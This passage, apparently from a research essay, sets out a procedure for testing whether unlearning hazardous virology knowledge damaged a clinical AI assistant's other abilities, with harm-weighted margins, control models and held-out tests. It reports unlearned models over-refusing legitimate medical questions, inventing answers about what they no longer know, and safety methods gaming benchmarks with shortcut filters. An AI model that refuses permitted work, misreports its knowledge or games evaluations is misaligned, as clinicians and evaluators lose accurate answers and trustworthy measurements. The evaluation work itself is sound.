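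CheckList is a limited source of abilities because its suggested rows, such as negation and word order, come from linguistics, and because Ribeiro and colleagues designed it for models with one narrow task. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) extends the columns of the grid by adapting CheckList's typos and synonym swaps to large language models, but the rows for a clinical assistant still have to come from clinicians.

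The questions should also test behaviour, since an assistant can keep its knowledge and still refuse to use it, a difference CapTrack labels CAN and WILL. If knowledge has been removed, the assistant should admit when it no longer knows something, because a made-up answer about a virus is more dangerous for a doctor than no answer. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) argues that unlearned models often fail to do this. It scores models on whether they stay honest about what they kept, acknowledge what they lost and stay consistent when asked again.

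A multiple-choice exam can't measure most of this. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports scores on MMLU, one such exam, only for comparison with older work and recommends against using it to judge usefulness. It also uses a judge to compare the unlearned model's answers with the original model's. A win rate near 50% means quality has stayed the same.

### Setting margins by the stakes

If margins depended only on how often people use an ability, outbreak recognition would barely count. A simple formula combines frequency with harm:

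expected extra harm per month = u × m × h

Here u is the number of questions per month that need the ability, m is the margin, and h is the chance that a bad answer harms a patient. Suppose clinicians ask 10,000 questions a month about doses, and one bad answer in 10,000 harms a patient. A margin of three percentage points allows 300 more bad answers a month, or about one harmed patient every three years. If they ask 100 questions a month about possible outbreaks, but one bad answer in 100 harms a patient, the same margin allows the same rate of harm.

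The company can choose the largest harm it would accept, H, and set m = H / (u × h). It also needs to cap m, because the formula could permit the total loss of a very rare ability. The values of h will be rough guesses, but writing them down lets clinicians dispute them.

The table below is an example, not a recommended standard. It allows a loss of up to 3 points where a bad answer could directly harm a patient, 5 where the harm is less direct, and 8 where a clinician would probably notice and correct the problem.

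| Ability | Reason to include it | Test | Margin (points) | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory virology | Closest to the target | Short written answers | 5 | 728 |
| Diagnosing viral infections | Close to the target; missed diagnoses | Written case descriptions | 3 | 2,022 |
| Antiviral drugs and vaccines | Close to the target; wrong treatment | Cases with age, weight and allergies | 3 | 2,022 |
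| Recognising a possible outbreak | Rare, but many people at risk | Sets of cases, some with a common cause | 3 | 2,022 |
| Other infections and immunology | Next in distance | Short written answers | 5 | 728 |
| Doses and interactions of other drugs | Frequent use; wrong treatment | Calculations with realistic numbers | 3 | 2,022 |
| Other medical specialties | Frequent use; far from the target | Written case descriptions | 5 | 728 |
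| Answering alarming but legitimate questions | Likely side effect: over-refusal | Share answered helpfully, such as on overdoses | 5 | 728 |
| Admitting ignorance | Likely side effect: made-up answers | Questions the model can't answer, each asked twice | 5 | 728 |
| Explaining a diagnosis to patients | Frequent use; several languages | Clinicians rate clarity and accuracy | 8 | 285 |

The question counts come from the earlier sample-size formula, assuming 14% churn and a 5% chance of wrongly passing each ability. With these counts, each test has 97.5% power, so an undamaged model would pass all ten about 78% of the time if the results were independent. The 14% is Singh's median for MMLU, and churn on written answers may differ.

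With RMU, Zephyr-7B's loss on MMLU's virology questions was more than five times the margin that the table allows for introductory virology.

### Searching for what the list missed

The model may have lost abilities other than the company's chosen ten, however carefully the company chose them. An adaptive search uses each result to choose the next question, so it finds failures faster than a fixed list. *ProbeLLM* (2026) alternates between trying new topics and testing questions close to known failures. It then groups the failures into failure modes, which are recurring patterns with a common cause. A failure mode such as "writes nonsense when a question names a virus" would be more useful to the company than fifty bad answers.

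A search for failures can't show how common they are, and neither can Ko and colleagues' 98.7% failure rate. To estimate frequency, the company needs a random sample of real questions that played no part in the search. If the new assistant answers well all 1,000 sampled questions that the original answered well, the company can be 95% confident that the new one fails on fewer than about 0.3% of such questions. On 20,000 questions a month, that could still mean up to about 60 failures.

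Asking each question once may also miss failures, because models usually choose their words partly at random. A model that fails a question 5% of the time has a 60% chance of passing it ten times in a row. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) distinguishes estimating the overall failure rate from finding the prompts that carry a risk of failure. A few attempts at each prompt may be enough to estimate the rate but still miss many of the risky prompts. The paper uses predicted risk to rank the prompts that have not yet produced a failure, then uses most of the further attempts on the highest-ranked ones.

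A company can estimate the rate of very rare failures without counting them directly, though the estimate can be wrong. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes failures more frequent, labels 1,024 outputs and uses them to estimate the ordinary rate. It compares its estimates with direct counts for 41 kinds of failure. When the amplified failures had little overlap with the ordinary ones, estimates based on reweighting the samples could be far too low or far too high. A direct count is safer when the company can do one.

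### Training a harmless control

Any further training changes a model somewhat, so a before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of unlearning with the effect of training in general. To separate them, the company can train a third model from the same original. The control gets the same number of examples and training steps, at the same learning rate, but all of its text is harmless. If s is a model's score on one ability, then:

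s(original) − s(unlearned) = [s(original) − s(control)] + [s(control) − s(unlearned)]

The first bracket is the loss from training in general, and the second is the loss specific to unlearning. The margin applies to the total because that is what clinicians experience. The split helps the company decide what to fix, since gentler training settings might reduce the first loss and a better unlearning method might reduce the second. Running the adaptive search on the control as well would show how many failures it finds in a model that has unlearned nothing.

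The nearest published example is in *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023), which introduced the method later known as LLMU. For comparison, the paper also fine-tuned each model on ordinary books, using a similar amount of computation. It measured usefulness by having an automatic scorer rate the models' answers to TruthfulQA questions. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

| Model | Measure | Original | Trained on books | Gradient ascent | Gradient ascent with irrelevant replies |
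|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | Harmful replies (%) | 47 | 34.5 | 1 | 6 |
| OPT-1.3B | TruthfulQA score | −3.60 | −5.26 | −3.84 | −2.98 |
| OPT-2.7B | Harmful replies (%) | 52.5 | 15 | 1.5 | 3 |
| OPT-2.7B | TruthfulQA score | −3.61 | −5.41 | −3.28 | −2.96 |
| Llama 2 7B | Harmful replies (%) | 54 | 51 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 2 7B | TruthfulQA score | −3.34 | −2.94 | −4.25 | −3.44 |

Training on books cut OPT-2.7B's harmful replies from 52.5% to 15%, so much of the apparent safety benefit in that model could have come from almost any kind of training. The same training barely changed Llama 2's harmful replies, which is a reason to train a control for each model instead of reusing another model's result.

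However, the control's own training can also change how often it refuses. Fraser and colleagues review evidence that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, including a case where the training data were school mathematics problems. If the control refuses less than the original model did, comparing the unlearned model with the control will exaggerate the over-refusal that unlearning caused. The company should therefore report scores for the original, control and unlearned models.

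Vishnubhotla and colleagues similarly isolated a safety method's effect on capability by fine-tuning models on the same data with LoRA, which trains small add-on weights, and with SafeLoRA, a version meant to preserve safety. SafeLoRA made both Llama models safer but consistently less capable than LoRA did. The Qwen models had mixed results, and on one science dataset an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model became both less safe and less accurate.

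### Keeping the final test separate

The books comparison is flawed, which shows why the company needs a separate final test. *Large Language Model Unlearning* used TruthfulQA both as its retain set and to measure usefulness, so the unlearned models had trained on the benchmark, while the models trained on books had not. With TruthfulQA as retain data, the two OPT models' scores rose in three of the four unlearning runs in the table.

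The paper attributes one group of higher scores to randomness in sampling. Training may also have contributed, because the irrelevant replies the models learned to give could also come from the retain set. Either way, removing harmful behaviour probably didn't make the models better at answering ordinary questions. The same thing happened with Ko and colleagues' three Mistral models.

Another experiment in the paper shows that such a score can miss damage to the model. The researchers trained Llama 2 to stop giving wrong answers to misleading factual questions, again with TruthfulQA as the retain set. The TruthfulQA score rose from −3.47 to −2.10. But on new misleading questions, which were harmless, more than 80% of the text the model generated was a single repeated character.

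The practice has continued. *CURaTE* (2026) lists the retain sets that other methods needed in its experiments, and one has 817 TruthfulQA questions, as many as the entire benchmark. Training a model on all of them would leave no TruthfulQA questions for an independent test.

Some recent papers keep training and test material separate. *Unlearning That Lasts* uses 400 questions in training and another 100 for testing, each in its original wording and six paraphrases. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* trains on retain topics close to the target and reserves more distant ones for evaluation. It found that an older procedure, which tested retention on the training questions, made unlearning look more successful than it was.

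Holding out whole subjects is a harder test than holding out questions. *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection* (2025) tested methods with a retain set that covered only one of the subjects the model was meant to keep. On social science questions, most methods lost about 15 points, while the paper's own method lost less than five. In the hospital example, the company could include cardiology in the retain set, leave out kidney disease, and then test both.

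The final test must also not be used to choose a checkpoint. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and each measured score has an independent random error of about two points. The checkpoint with the highest score will appear about three points better than it is, and that error could be as large as the whole margin. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls this the winner's curse and proposes repeatedly splitting the questions, using one part to weigh the candidates and the other to score the result. A company that plans to release one specific model can simply reserve a set of questions for the final test and use it once.

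### Which steps are proposals

Researchers have used several of these steps in published work on language models. They have tested at increasing distances from the target, searched adaptively for failures, measured behaviour as well as knowledge, and kept retain data apart from test data. A few have set limits in advance, including Doshi and Stickland for MMLU and Kasliwal and colleagues for over-refusal.

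The other steps are mostly proposals. None of the safety papers compared earlier bases its margins on the harm a loss would cause, follows an adaptive search with a frequency estimate on randomly chosen real questions, or trains a harmless control matched to the intervention. Publishing results for every question is more common for compressed models than for safety interventions. The procedure as a whole therefore has no track record, and a trial might show that some steps add little.

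### Objections

The list can never be complete, so the company can limit itself to claiming that the assistant kept ten named abilities within stated margins and that a random sample of real questions revealed few other failures. Testing can't rule out losses that are both unlisted and too rare to appear in the sample, so the company also needs a way for clinicians to report failures after release.

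Broader testing costs more, and most of the expense would be in writing the questions and paying clinicians to check the grading. Running the tests would cost less. The ten tests in the table need 12,013 questions, fewer than the 14,042 in MMLU, so testing the original, control and unlearned models means about 36,000 answers. The company could reduce the expense by having an automatic judge grade most answers, after comparing the judge with clinicians on a sample. It could also reuse questions for later versions, as long as nobody trains on them. An academic group with less money can test three abilities well and limit its claim to those.

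A harder problem is that developers optimise for published tests. Thaker and colleagues found that ECO's classifier for hazardous questions had learned to detect the word "college", which the testing program put in the heading of many harmless MMLU questions. Without the headings, its accuracy fell to 37%, worse than guessing. They also got nearly perfect results on TOFU with a filter that blocked any exchange containing a forgotten author's full name.

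New benchmarks don't solve this for long. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, cites an analysis of 60 benchmarks in which 29 no longer distinguished well between the best models, including 42.9% of those less than two years old. Both real progress and training on the test can cause this.

The company could publish its procedure, sample questions and the result for every question, but keep the wording of the final test private until it retires the test. Outsiders would then find it harder to spot bad questions, so an independent evaluator should hold the test and check it. CheckList's templates could make it easier to replace used questions.

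Evaluators can also choose margins that suit them. A company that expects a four-point loss can set the margin at five and justify it as a judgement about stakes, or it can leave the weakest ability off the list. Fixing the list and the margins before unlearning makes this harder but doesn't prevent it, because a developer may already know from earlier runs which abilities suffer. Clinicians who don't work for the company would be better placed to choose both. Publishing the confidence interval for each loss would also let a hospital apply a stricter limit.
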